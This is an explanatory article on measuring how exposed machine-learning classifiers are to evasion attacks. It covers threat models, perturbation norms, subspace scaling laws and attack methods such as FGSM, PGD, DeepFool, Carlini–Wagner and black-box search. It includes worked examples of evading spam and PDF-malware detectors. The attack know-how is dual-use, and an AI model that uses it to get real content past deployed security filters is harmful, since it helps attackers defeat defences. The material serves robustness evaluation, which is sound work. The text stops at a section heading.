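# Measuring a classifier's exposure to evasion attacks: how many input directions an attacker can exploit

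## Evasion attacks and what an attack surface means for a classifier

An evasion attack changes an input so that a machine-learning classifier already in use gives the wrong answer. For example, a spammer might add harmless words to an advertisement so that a spam filter lets it through, or an attacker might change a photograph's pixel values too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier identify the wrong object. The usual test of a classifier's resistance checks only whether one such change exists within a fixed limit. Some researchers, borrowing the idea of a program's attack surface from software security, also ask how many successful changes exist, in how many independent directions, and how much of the space within the attacker's reach they fill.

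### How a classifier reaches its answer

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the list has 3,072 numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. For an email, it may hold a 1 or a 0 for every word in a vocabulary. The function computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. With only two classes, one score is enough. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) writes this score as g(x). The classifier labels the input x legitimate if g(x) is below zero and malicious otherwise.

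Training adjusts the classifier's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the scores favour a wrong label and small when they favour the right one. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then updates the weights accordingly.

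The same calculus works on the input. With the weights fixed, the input gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each of the 3,072 input numbers increases. It points in the direction where a tiny change to the input raises the loss fastest, so most attacks start from it.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. With two classes, it is where g(x) = 0. If the classifier is linear, g(x) is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant, w·x + b. The boundary is then flat, the gradient of g is w everywhere, and the distance from x to the boundary is |g(x)| divided by the length of w. For a neural network, the boundary is generally bent and the gradient of g varies with x, so no such simple formula gives the distance.

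### What the attacker may change

A perturbation is a vector δ that the attacker adds to an input x, producing x + δ. The budget, ε, is the maximum size of δ. If δ is within the budget and the classifier gets x + δ wrong, then x + δ is an adversarial example. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning and is a separate kind of attack from evasion.

Researchers mostly use three measures of size to define "largest". For example, an attacker might add the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) to an input of three numbers.

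| Measure | Rule | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | square root of the sum of the squares | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ norm | largest single change, ignoring sign | 0.4 |
| ℓ0 "norm" | how many numbers change at all | 2 |

The ℓ0 norm is not strictly a norm in the mathematical sense, but it is usually called one. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 just allows this perturbation, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or an ℓ0 budget of 1 rules it out. The gap between the measures widens as the input gets longer. For example, adding 0.01 to each of 3,072 numbers gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55, so the evaluator needs to specify the norm along with the budget.

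The budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues point out that an input that barely crosses the boundary is a poor attack, because the defender can stop it by moving the decision threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore aims to push the score as far to the legitimate side as the budget allows.

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the labels or scores that come back. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, describes a gray-box case in between, where the attacker knows the kind of classifier and the features it uses, trains a substitute on similar data, and attacks the substitute, hoping the attack also works on the original. The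 survey also cautions that even a black-box attacker knows something about the classifier. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels. Anyone attacking a malware detector that watches programs run must at least know that it does so, since inserting code that never runs would have no effect on it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which an attack finds no evasion within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds evasions for 400 of those 950. The classifier's ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. A better attack might find evasions for 300 more, which would lower robust accuracy to 25% without any change to the classifier. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

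### From spam filters to image classifiers

Biggio and Roli trace the study of these attacks to work on spam filtering in 2004. Many papers date it to 2014, when deep networks for image recognition turned out to be vulnerable, but Biggio and Roli call that a misconception.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the filter and the spammer as players in a game where every change to a message lowers the spammer's score. In the simplest version, each added word subtracted one point and a message that got through earned 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up separate evidence from each word, so the spammer's best plan was to add the words that counted most heavily as signs of legitimate mail. Of 481 spam messages, 94 passed the filter unmodified, and all 481 passed once the spammer could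 add words. A filter rebuilt to counter this strategy let 93 through. This result assumed that each side knew how the other's score was calculated, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

Nine years later Biggio and colleagues generalised the attack from word lists to any classifier whose score has a gradient. They tested it mainly on a detector of malicious PDF files that counts occurrences of about 100 structural keywords. Removing a keyword tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add them. With the detector set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake, an attacker who knew the model evaded a linear support vector machine (a standard classifier with a flat boundary) almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who had only a substitute model trained on 100 files did nearly as well.

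The same experiments showed that an attack can fail even when evasions exist. Neural networks seemed much more robust than the support vector machines because their score is almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was too small to guide the attack, which stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that moved the search towards typical legitimate files, far more of the attacks on the networks succeeded.

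Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a network's answer while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Accuracy was 0% on the resulting images, but 51% on images with much larger random noise. Evasions lay close to the original images and random noise mostly missed them, so the direction of a perturbation mattered far more than its size.

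*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a follow-up published the next year, highlights two more findings from the earlier paper. On some datasets, people could not see the difference between the altered image and the original, and the same altered image often fooled classifiers with a different design or different training data. The follow-up also shows that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

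At the end of their paper, Szegedy and colleagues left open how often such inputs occur. Their method could show that an evasion existed near an image, but not whether it was rare or one of a great many.

### The attack surface in software and in machine learning

Software engineers had already faced a similar problem. Nearly all programs can be broken into, so knowing that one can be is not much help. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing compared the security of different versions of a system by counting attack opportunities rather than bugs or vulnerability reports. They counted these opportunities along three dimensions: targets and enablers, channels and protocols, and access rights.

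Manadhata and Wing's later metric gives each opportunity a weight. It covers the resources that an attacker can use through a program's entry and exit points, where data comes in or goes out. These resources are methods (pieces of code that an outsider can call), channels such as network connections, and data items such as files. Each contributes its damage potential divided by the effort needed to reach it. For a method, the metric estimates damage potential from the method's privilege and effort from the access rights that a caller needs. With invented values, a method that runs with full system privilege (damage 5) and that anyone may call (effort 1) contributes 5, while a method with ordinary privilege (damage 3) that only an administrator may call (effort 4) contributes 0.75. The metric totals the contributions separately for methods, channels and data items.

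Howard and colleagues reason that a system with a more exposed attack surface is a likelier target because it offers attackers more opportunities. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that a count alone cannot establish. Likewise, a larger measured attack surface does not establish that a classifier will be attacked more.

In machine learning, "attack surface" has two largely unrelated meanings. Usually it means a list of the parts of a system that somebody could attack. Herpig, in *Attack surface of machine learning*, divides the list into the training environment, the deployment environment and the outside world, and looks for threats at each stage of the machine-learning process. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) instead follows the data from the sensors or repositories that supply it, through the software that processes it and the model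 that computes an output, to the system that acts on that output. Engineers need such a list to decide where to put defences. But evasion is one entry on the list, which doesn't show how vulnerable a particular classifier is to it.

The other meaning is geometric, and it is the subject here. Fix one input x with correct label y, a norm and a budget ε. Some of the perturbations within the budget make the classifier err. Call that set

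S(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the classifier's answer to x + δ is not y }.

In the geometric sense, a classifier's attack surface is the extent of S(x), the set of changes to an input x that succeed in evading the classifier. An exposure measure is any number that describes this extent beyond whether the set is empty. Bradley's attack-surface metric for classifiers is one such measure. The analogy with software is loose in one respect, because the software metric counts opportunities for attack whether or not a flaw lies behind them, while S(x) excludes changes that fail.

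### Why pass or fail is not enough

Robust accuracy depends only on whether S(x) is empty for each test input. Suppose every input has some successful perturbations around it, and a defence removes 99% of them at each input. An attack that reliably finds the remaining 1% still succeeds on every input, so robust accuracy stays at zero. An evaluator who sees only that figure will conclude that the defence did nothing.

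Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, since a classifier that does better on unaltered inputs may lose accuracy faster as the attacker's budget grows. The plot is an improvement on testing at a single budget, but it adds only how far away the nearest evasion lies, not how many directions lead to one. Two classifiers can have the same curve even if one has a few isolated evasions at each distance and the other is wrong over half the space beyond that distance.

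Whether the missing 99% matters depends on the attacker. A white-box attacker with a good search method needs only one evasion and may find it as quickly as before, so for that attacker the zero is an accurate summary. If successful perturbations fall from 1 in 100 of those allowed to 1 in 10,000, an attacker who has to guess at random needs an expected 10,000 guesses instead of 100, which may be more queries than the system's owner tolerates. An attacker under side constraints, like the one who can add PDF keywords but not remove them, can use only some of the perturbations in S(x), and a smaller S(x) is less likely to contain any of the usable ones. These are reasons to think the extent of S(x) could matter, but they are not evidence that any particular measure of it predicts what attackers achieve.

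The phrase "99% of the successful perturbations" is also ambiguous. If the inputs can vary continuously, S(x) normally contains infinitely many perturbations, so a percentage of them has no meaning without a rule for weighting one region against another. Different rules give different exposure measures.

### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

In an invented example simple enough to calculate exactly, an input x has 3,072 numbers, like a 32 by 32 colour image. The classifier has a single flat decision boundary at an ℓ2 distance of r = 0.05 from x, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5, ten times that distance. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each number by about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The example ignores the limits on valid pixel values.

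Let u be the unit vector pointing from x straight at the boundary. A perturbation δ succeeds when it moves the input more than 0.05 along u (u·δ > 0.05), regardless of its components in the other 3,071 directions. The allowed perturbations form a ball of radius 0.5 around x. The boundary cuts this ball close to its centre, and S(x) is the part on the far side. This input counts as a failure when computing robust accuracy.

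A flat boundary is exact for linear classifiers, which evasion attacks also defeat, but it is an idealisation for neural networks. A smooth boundary is nearly flat over a small enough region. At ten times the distance from the input to the boundary, bends in a real network's boundary could make the flat approximation much less accurate.

Three quantities describe how much of the region around an input x lies beyond the decision boundary. The number of adversarial directions is how many mutually perpendicular directions the attacker can choose so that a perturbation of length at most 0.5 along each one causes an error. The adversarial share is the fraction of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution over a stated neighbourhood of x, that the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial sparsity is how large a randomly placed part of the allowed perturbations must be before an attack confined to that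 part succeeds.

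## Setting out which input changes the attacker can make

Every exposure measure describes how much of an allowed set of perturbations succeeds, so the evaluator has to write that set down before measuring anything. Four choices fix it: the norm, the budget, the range of valid inputs, and the input dimensions under the attacker's control. In symbols, the allowed set at an input x is

A(x) = { δ in V : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ is a valid input },

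where V contains the directions open to the attacker. The successful perturbations S(x) are the members of A(x) that make the classifier err. Enlarging A(x) can only add successful perturbations, but it may raise or lower the fraction that succeed. Two exposure figures computed from different allowed sets are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier.

### Norm, budget and valid range

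An ℓ∞ budget describes an attacker who can change every pixel a little. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change on fewer pixels, and an ℓ0 budget lets the attacker replace a few pixels outright. All three roughly approximate what a person would notice.

The attacker's budget needs to be set carefully when inputs differ in size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per input number needed for an attack to succeed on 90% of the images. This change generally fell as the resolution rose. For one network that classified images of vegetable seeds after a denoising filter, it fell about fourfold, from 0.0000711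 to 0.0000176, with brightness measured on a scale of 0 to 1.

Measured by change per pixel, the large images were easier to attack than the small ones, but the ℓ2 norm reverses this ranking. Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of inputs and taking the square root gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.93 for the small images and 2.9 for the large ones, so an evaluator who applied the same ℓ2 limit to both sizes would find the large images harder to attack. Change per pixel is probably the better guide to what a viewer would see.

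The valid range of pixel values matters most when the budget is large. On a scale of 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 would let the attacker swap any image for any other. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) enforce the range by resetting any value outside it to the nearest limit after each step of the attack. The attacker then cannot always use the whole budget, because a pixel already at full brightness, for example, can only get darker.

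### An attacker confined to a few dimensions

Some attackers can change only part of the input. In a system that combines several sensors, for example, an attacker who has tampered with one sensor may control 50 of the 500 input numbers. Other attackers restrict themselves on purpose, because a black-box search over fewer dimensions can need fewer queries. In both cases V is a subspace, the set of all combinations of m fixed directions. Each direction can be a single pixel value or a pattern spread over the whole image.

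Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much this confinement hinders an attacker when the subspace is spanned by m randomly chosen directions. The attacker then uses the best perturbation within that subspace.

When the boundary is flat, a perturbation δ succeeds if u·δ exceeds r, where, as before, u is the unit vector pointing from x straight at the boundary and r is the boundary distance. The vector u is the sum of a part inside V, written Pu, and a part perpendicular to V. When δ lies in V, the perpendicular part contributes nothing to u·δ, so u·δ = Pu·δ. For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points along Pu, which makes it equal to ‖δ‖ times ‖Pu‖. The perturbation therefore needs a length of r / ‖Pu‖ to reach the boundary.

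It remains to find the length of Pu. Picking V at random while u stays fixed is equivalent to taking V as the first m coordinates and picking u at random. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry each square averages 1/d, so the first m of them add up to m/d on average. The length of Pu is therefore about √(m/d), and the smallest successful perturbation has a length of about

r √(d/m).

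In the running example, d = 3,072, r = 0.05 and the budget is 0.5.

| Random dimensions (m) | Typical smallest successful perturbation | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | no |
| 10 | 0.88 | no |
| 31 | 0.498 | just |
| 307 | 0.16 | yes |
| 3,072 | 0.05 | yes |

The required distance r√(d/m) equals the budget ε when m = d(r/ε)² = 30.7, so an attacker needs about 31 random dimensions, 1% of the input's total. With only one random direction, the attacker would need more than five times the budget. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that random noise mostly fails to produce the evasions that exist close to an image.

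The figure of 31 is typical rather than guaranteed, because the length of Pu varies between random subspaces. Slightly under half of all random 31-dimensional subspaces contain a successful perturbation within the budget, and raising that share to 95% takes about 46 dimensions. The variation shrinks as m grows. For a single flat boundary and 250 dimensions or more, the bounds of Fawzi and colleagues put the length of the smallest successful perturbation between about 0.89 and 1.14 times r√(d/m) with at least 90% probability.

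### Does the law hold for real networks?

Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version for curved boundaries, but in the running example it covers only boundaries that are close to flat across the entire space of valid images. They measure curvature using the radius of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it, at the point where the boundary bends most sharply. For 31 dimensions, at the same setting of their probability parameter, this radius would need to be about 61. That is larger than the distance between opposite corners of the space of valid images, which is √3072, or about 55.

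This curvature is hard to compute for a network with thousands of inputs, so the researchers plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of three networks near randomly chosen images. The boundaries bent very little except at junctions between different classes. For one network, they report that the curvature in the slice would satisfy the condition even for a subspace with 0.1% of the dimensions, although a slice can miss a sharp bend in another direction.

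Their direct measurements are better evidence. They took four networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (larger photographs). For each network they drew 1,000 images, picked a random subspace for each image, searched for the smallest successful perturbation inside it, and compared its length with r√(d/m). The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces ranging from the full input down to 1% of its dimensions.

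The worst average, 1.10, came from the CIFAR-10 network at 1% of the dimensions, which nearly matches the running example. A 10% longer perturbation would raise the break-even point from 31 dimensions to about 37, so the flat approximation works well here. But the networks were ordinary image classifiers of their time, and a defence that bends the boundary could change the result.

Besides random subspaces, which may look artificial, the researchers tried one made of meaningful patterns. They built perturbations from many copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. This subspace had about one dimension for every 228 in the image. The attack found a combination that changed the network's label to "pineapple" and was too faint to see.

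### Trading dimensions for budget

The √(d/m) law gives the length of a perturbation, and only in the ℓ2 norm. Godfrey and colleagues instead measured the share of images on which an attack succeeds, for several norms. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the input gradient while keeping the perturbation within a budget. For each image they drew a new random subspace, usually a random selection of the input values, and ran 16 steps inside it. They tested a small network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, varying both the budget and the number of dimensions.

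Plotting success against the budget gave a separate curve for each number of dimensions. The curves had the same shape and differed only in how far they stretched along the budget axis. They fell almost on top of one another when the researchers replaced the budget by

ε (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where dim V is the number of dimensions that the attacker controls (m above), dim X is the number in the whole input (d above), and p is the norm's index. For ℓ2, q is 2 and the exponent is 1/2, which agrees with the √(d/m) law. For ℓ∞, q is 1 and the exponent is 1.

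A linear classifier whose weights all have the same size w explains the difference. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change m pixels changes each by ε, so the score moves by mεw. An ℓ2 attacker whose total change has length ε changes each of the m pixels by ε/√m, so the score moves by √m εw. If some pixels become unavailable, the ℓ2 attacker can therefore change the others by more, while the ℓ∞ attacker cannot. When the weights differ in size, the same scaling holds on average over random selections of pixels.

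| Share of dimensions controlled | Budget needed in ℓ∞ | Budget needed in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 10% | 10× | 3.2× |
| 1% | 100× | 10× |

An attacker who succeeds with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 when controlling every pixel would need about 0.3 when controlling a tenth of them, which is a visible change. For a hundredth of the pixels, the formula gives 3, but no pixel can change by more than 1. The limited range of pixel values therefore stops this attacker well before the loss of dimensions alone would.

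The ResNet50's error rate under an ℓ∞ attack fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. This threshold does not apply to every attack. If success depends on both the budget and the share of dimensions, an attacker with more budget than needed can lose many dimensions before the success rate drops, while for an attacker with barely enough budget it drops immediately. In the running example the threshold is 1%, because the budget is ten times the boundary distance.

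Godfrey and colleagues' success rates include images that the classifier already got wrong before the attack. Their ResNet50 was about 73% accurate on unaltered images, so its curves start near 27% instead of zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images that the classifier first labels correctly, so the two sets of success rates are not directly comparable.

For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, p is 1 and the exponent 1/q is zero, so the formula implies that restricting the attacker to fewer dimensions does not weaken the attack. That is true if all the weights have the same size, since all pixels are then equally useful to the attacker. With unequal weights, the best ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier puts the whole budget on the most influential pixel, so how much the attack weakens depends on the most influential pixel that the attacker still controls.

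Godfrey and colleagues estimate the extra budget a restricted attacker needs by assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution. By their formula, an attacker who can change a tenth of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image needs only about 1.3 times the budget of one who can change them all. The correction helped for the smallest subspaces in their MNIST experiment but overshot for medium-sized ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some success rates fell at the largest budgets. A larger budget cannot make the best available attack worse, so the search for attacks was probably failing. These experiments leave the ℓ1 case unsettled.

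### Why chosen directions beat random ones

A real attacker does not have to pick the dimensions at random. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, measure how useful a subspace is to an attacker by using the gradient of the classifier's score at an input, scaled to length 1. The overlap, α, is the length of the part of this unit gradient that lies inside the subspace. In the flat example, α is ‖Pu‖, and the attacker needs a perturbation of length r/α. They call a subspace adversarially viable if α reaches a stated minimum on all but a stated fraction of inputs.

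With a flat boundary, a single direction is enough if it is the gradient direction u, because the overlap α is then 1 and the attacker needs only 0.05 in the running example. Even a subspace of 3,071 dimensions is useless if it is perpendicular to u, because the overlap is then zero and no budget is large enough. A random subspace of k dimensions lies between these cases, with an overlap of about √(k/d), which gives the √(d/m) law again.

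Dohmatob and colleagues derive from this a lower limit on the attacker's success rate. If the gradient is strong and nearly constant within the budget, the success rate of an attack in the subspace is at least the share of inputs whose margin is below roughly αε, minus a correction for inputs where these conditions fail. The margin is the score divided by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary. The proofs cover classifiers with two classes. Among neural networks, they cover only those whose weights are random or have moved little from their random starting values, though training may set the last layer freely. The limits also held in experiments on fully trained networks, which the proofs do not cover.

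An attacker can find a good subspace by collecting gradients at many inputs and keeping the k directions that account for most of their variation. Suppose, for illustration, that ten directions account for half of the variation in the running example. The theorem guarantees an overlap of at least 0.5 on at least a third of inputs. On those inputs, a perturbation of length 0.1 within the subspace would reach a flat boundary at distance 0.05, while a perturbation within ten random dimensions would typically need a length of 0.88. A random subspace would need 768 dimensions for the same overlap.

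This works only if gradients at different inputs point in similar directions. In the researchers' experiments they did, and one direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other. When the researchers applied the same perturbation along that direction to separate test images, the share of answers that changed grew rapidly as the budget rose.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to expect good subspaces to be small. Near an input, a network's scores are approximately linear, so the smallest perturbation that changes the answer points along the difference between the gradients of the correct class's score and its closest rival's. It therefore lies in the span of the class-score gradients, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For CIFAR-10, that is at most 10 dimensions out of 3,072. But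 the gradients change from input to input, so this does not give the attacker one small subspace that works for every input.

A black-box attacker cannot compute those gradients on the target. Liu and colleagues instead take gradients from a different network on unrelated data, train a second model to compress them into a few dimensions, and search only within those dimensions. Several existing black-box attacks succeeded more often and needed fewer queries with this restriction. This result supports choosing the subspace, but it does not test the scaling laws, because the experiment compares a chosen subspace with the original attacks and does not vary the size of a random one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not test the laws either, because they change the size of the whole input and let the attacker control all of it.

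The laws are most useful to an evaluator as a first estimate. If an attacker can reach 50 of 500 inputs, the ℓ2 success rate at a budget of ε should be close to the full-access rate at ε/3.2, provided those 50 inputs matter about as much as 50 chosen at random. Inputs that all come from one sensor may matter far more or far less. An evaluator who knows which inputs are exposed can avoid this assumption by running the attack on exactly those inputs.

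## Searching for an evasion with gradient and optimisation attacks

After defining the allowed set A(x), the evaluator has to find out whether any perturbation in it makes the classifier err. Trying them all is impossible, because even if each of 3,072 input numbers could only rise or fall by one set amount, there would be 2^3,072 combinations. An attack is a procedure that looks for a successful perturbation in far fewer steps, usually by following the input gradient.

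A fixed-budget attack searches for any evasion within ε. A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, so it estimates the boundary distance r. Several exposure measures run these searches within part of A(x) or repeat them in perpendicular directions, so a weak search makes those measures wrong too.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss L at x, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input number by the full budget in that direction:

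x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

If the loss were a linear function of the input, no ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε could raise it more than moving every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss, because each number would add its own slope times its own change. The ℓ2 form, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as "Fast Gradient L2", keeps the whole gradient and divides it by its length, so the step is ε · ∇L(x) / ‖∇L(x)‖.

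Take an invented filter with three features between 0 and 1 and the score g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.3. The filter labels an input malicious if g is above zero. The attacker starts from the malicious input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), which scores 0.7. The loss rises as the score falls, so its gradient points along (−2, 1, −0.5). With a budget of 0.25, the two forms give these results:

| Step | Perturbation | New input | New score |
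|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.45, 0.15) | −0.175 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.218, 0.109, −0.055) | (0.282, 0.309, 0.345) | 0.127 |

The ℓ∞ step evades the filter but the ℓ2 step does not, because an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 allows less total change. The filter is linear, so each step is the best one available, and no other ℓ2 change within the budget would evade it. The distance to the boundary is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2 in ℓ∞, where 3.5 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and 0.7/2.29 = 0.31 in ℓ2, where 2.29 is the length of the weight vector.

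The same holds for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. One such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images and 99% of images altered by one FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

For a neural network the step is only an approximation, because the gradient at x may not predict the loss well at a distance of ε. The survey reports FGSM error rates on ImageNet of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget helped the attacker very little. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that on some datasets FGSM could not get some images misclassified, however large they made ε.

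### Many small steps inside the budget

PGD, the attack that Godfrey and colleagues ran inside random subspaces, fixes this by recomputing the gradient as it goes. It takes a step of size α, smaller than ε, and then applies a projection Π, which moves the result to the nearest point within the budget:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ).

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection limits the change in each input number to ε. For an ℓ2 budget, it scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. In the three-feature example, three steps of 0.1 take the perturbation to (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3), and the projection brings it back to (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25), the same perturbation that FGSM finds. When the decision boundary is curved, the two attacks can find quite different perturbations.

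PGD can also get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but not the highest within the budget, so evaluators run it several times from random starting points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. But the maxima lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, which suggests that one image can have evasions in many places.

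Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that no other attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD, though they concede that isolated higher maxima may exist. All 100,000 runs followed the gradient, so they would all tend to miss an evasion that the gradient does not lead to.

### Looking for the nearest evasion

DeepFool is a minimum-distance attack based on the flat-boundary formula. It treats the score as linear around the current point, jumps to where that linear approximation reaches zero, and repeats from there until the answer changes. With two classes, each jump is

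−g(x) ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖².

On the three-feature filter, a single step of (−0.267, 0.133, −0.067) lands exactly on the boundary, at the distance of 0.31 found above. The attack lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each of the other classes and steps towards the nearest.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared attacks by the average ℓ2 length of their perturbations, as a share of the image's ℓ2 length. For one MNIST network it was 0.20 with DeepFool, 0.25 with the slower method of Szegedy and colleagues, and 1.0 with FGSM. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because FGSM spreads its change over all pixels and used one ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Even so, an evaluator who took FGSM's figure for the boundary distance would have overestimated it by a factor of at least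 five. DeepFool's figure may also be too high, because each step is only locally optimal.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), spends more computation to get closer. It looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f is zero once the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and positive before that. The form that worked best takes the highest score among the other classes, subtracts the score of the wanted class, and replaces negative results with zero. The constant c sets how much success matters compared with size. If c is too small the attack settles for a tiny perturbation that fails, and if it is too large the attack succeeds with a needlessly big one. On MNIST, attacks rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always did with c above 1, so the attack searches for the smallest c that works. To keep pixels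 in the valid range, it writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and searches over w.

The attack targets one chosen wrong class, so estimating the boundary distance means running it for every wrong class and taking the shortest distance. Random restarts help minimum-distance attacks too. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes an attack that restarts from random points half as far from the original input as the closest evasion found so far.

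### Changing as few numbers as possible

The ℓ0 norm counts changed inputs, so it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one input changes and stays flat as that input moves further, which leaves no useful gradient. A greedy search can avoid this problem by changing the most influential pixels first and stopping when the classifier's answer changes. In the three-feature filter, lowering x₁ from 0.5 to 0 takes the score from 0.7 to −0.3, so changing one feature is enough to change the answer.

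*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count of changed input numbers with a smooth function that has a gradient. An input number changed by δᵢ contributes δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001), which is 0.996 for a change of 0.5, 0.91 for a change of 0.1 and 0.09 for a change of 0.01. After every step, the attack sets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the input still fools the classifier and lowers it otherwise.

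σ-zero and competing attacks ran for up to 1,000 iterations each on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Each image has 784 pixels.

| Attack | Success with at most 24 pixels | Success with no limit | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 1.0% | 91.7% | 463 |
| EAD | 2.1% | 100% | 48 |
| VFGA | 5.0% | 99.95% | 57 |
| FMN | 50.7% | 99.4% | 24 |
| Brendel and Bethge | 56.5% | 100% | 18 |
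| σ-zero | 98.0% | 100% | 9 |

SparseFool and EAD were built for the ℓ1 norm, which partly explains their poor results. But the other four attacks all target ℓ0, and their success rates at 24 pixels range from 5% to 98% on the same network. An evaluator who used only VFGA would have called the network highly robust to attacks on 24 pixels.

### Attacks without the gradient

A black-box attacker must search using only the scores or labels the classifier returns. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, note that the number of queries may also be limited.

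An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input number at a time and recording how the score changes. For an input of 3,072 numbers, this takes 3,073 queries per gradient, including one for the unchanged input, so 20 steps of PGD would need about 61,000 queries. Random search often needs fewer queries. The attacker tries a random change, keeps it if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the other classes' scores, and tries another. Square Attack does this by changing square patches of the image.

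When an attacker sees only the classifier's labels, small changes to x usually reveal nothing because the label stays the same. The attacker can start from an image that the classifier already puts in another class and move towards x. About ten steps of binary search between the two images find where the label changes, to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. Near that point, some small random changes alter the label, and the average of those that produce a wrong label points roughly across the boundary. The attacker uses that direction to find a crossing closer to x, then repeats the search.

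| Attack | What it needs | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD | gradient | an evasion within ε |
| DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner | gradient | the nearest evasion |
| σ-zero | gradient | the evasion that changes fewest inputs |
| Square Attack | scores | an evasion within ε |
| Search along the boundary | labels | the nearest evasion |

### What a success or a failure establishes

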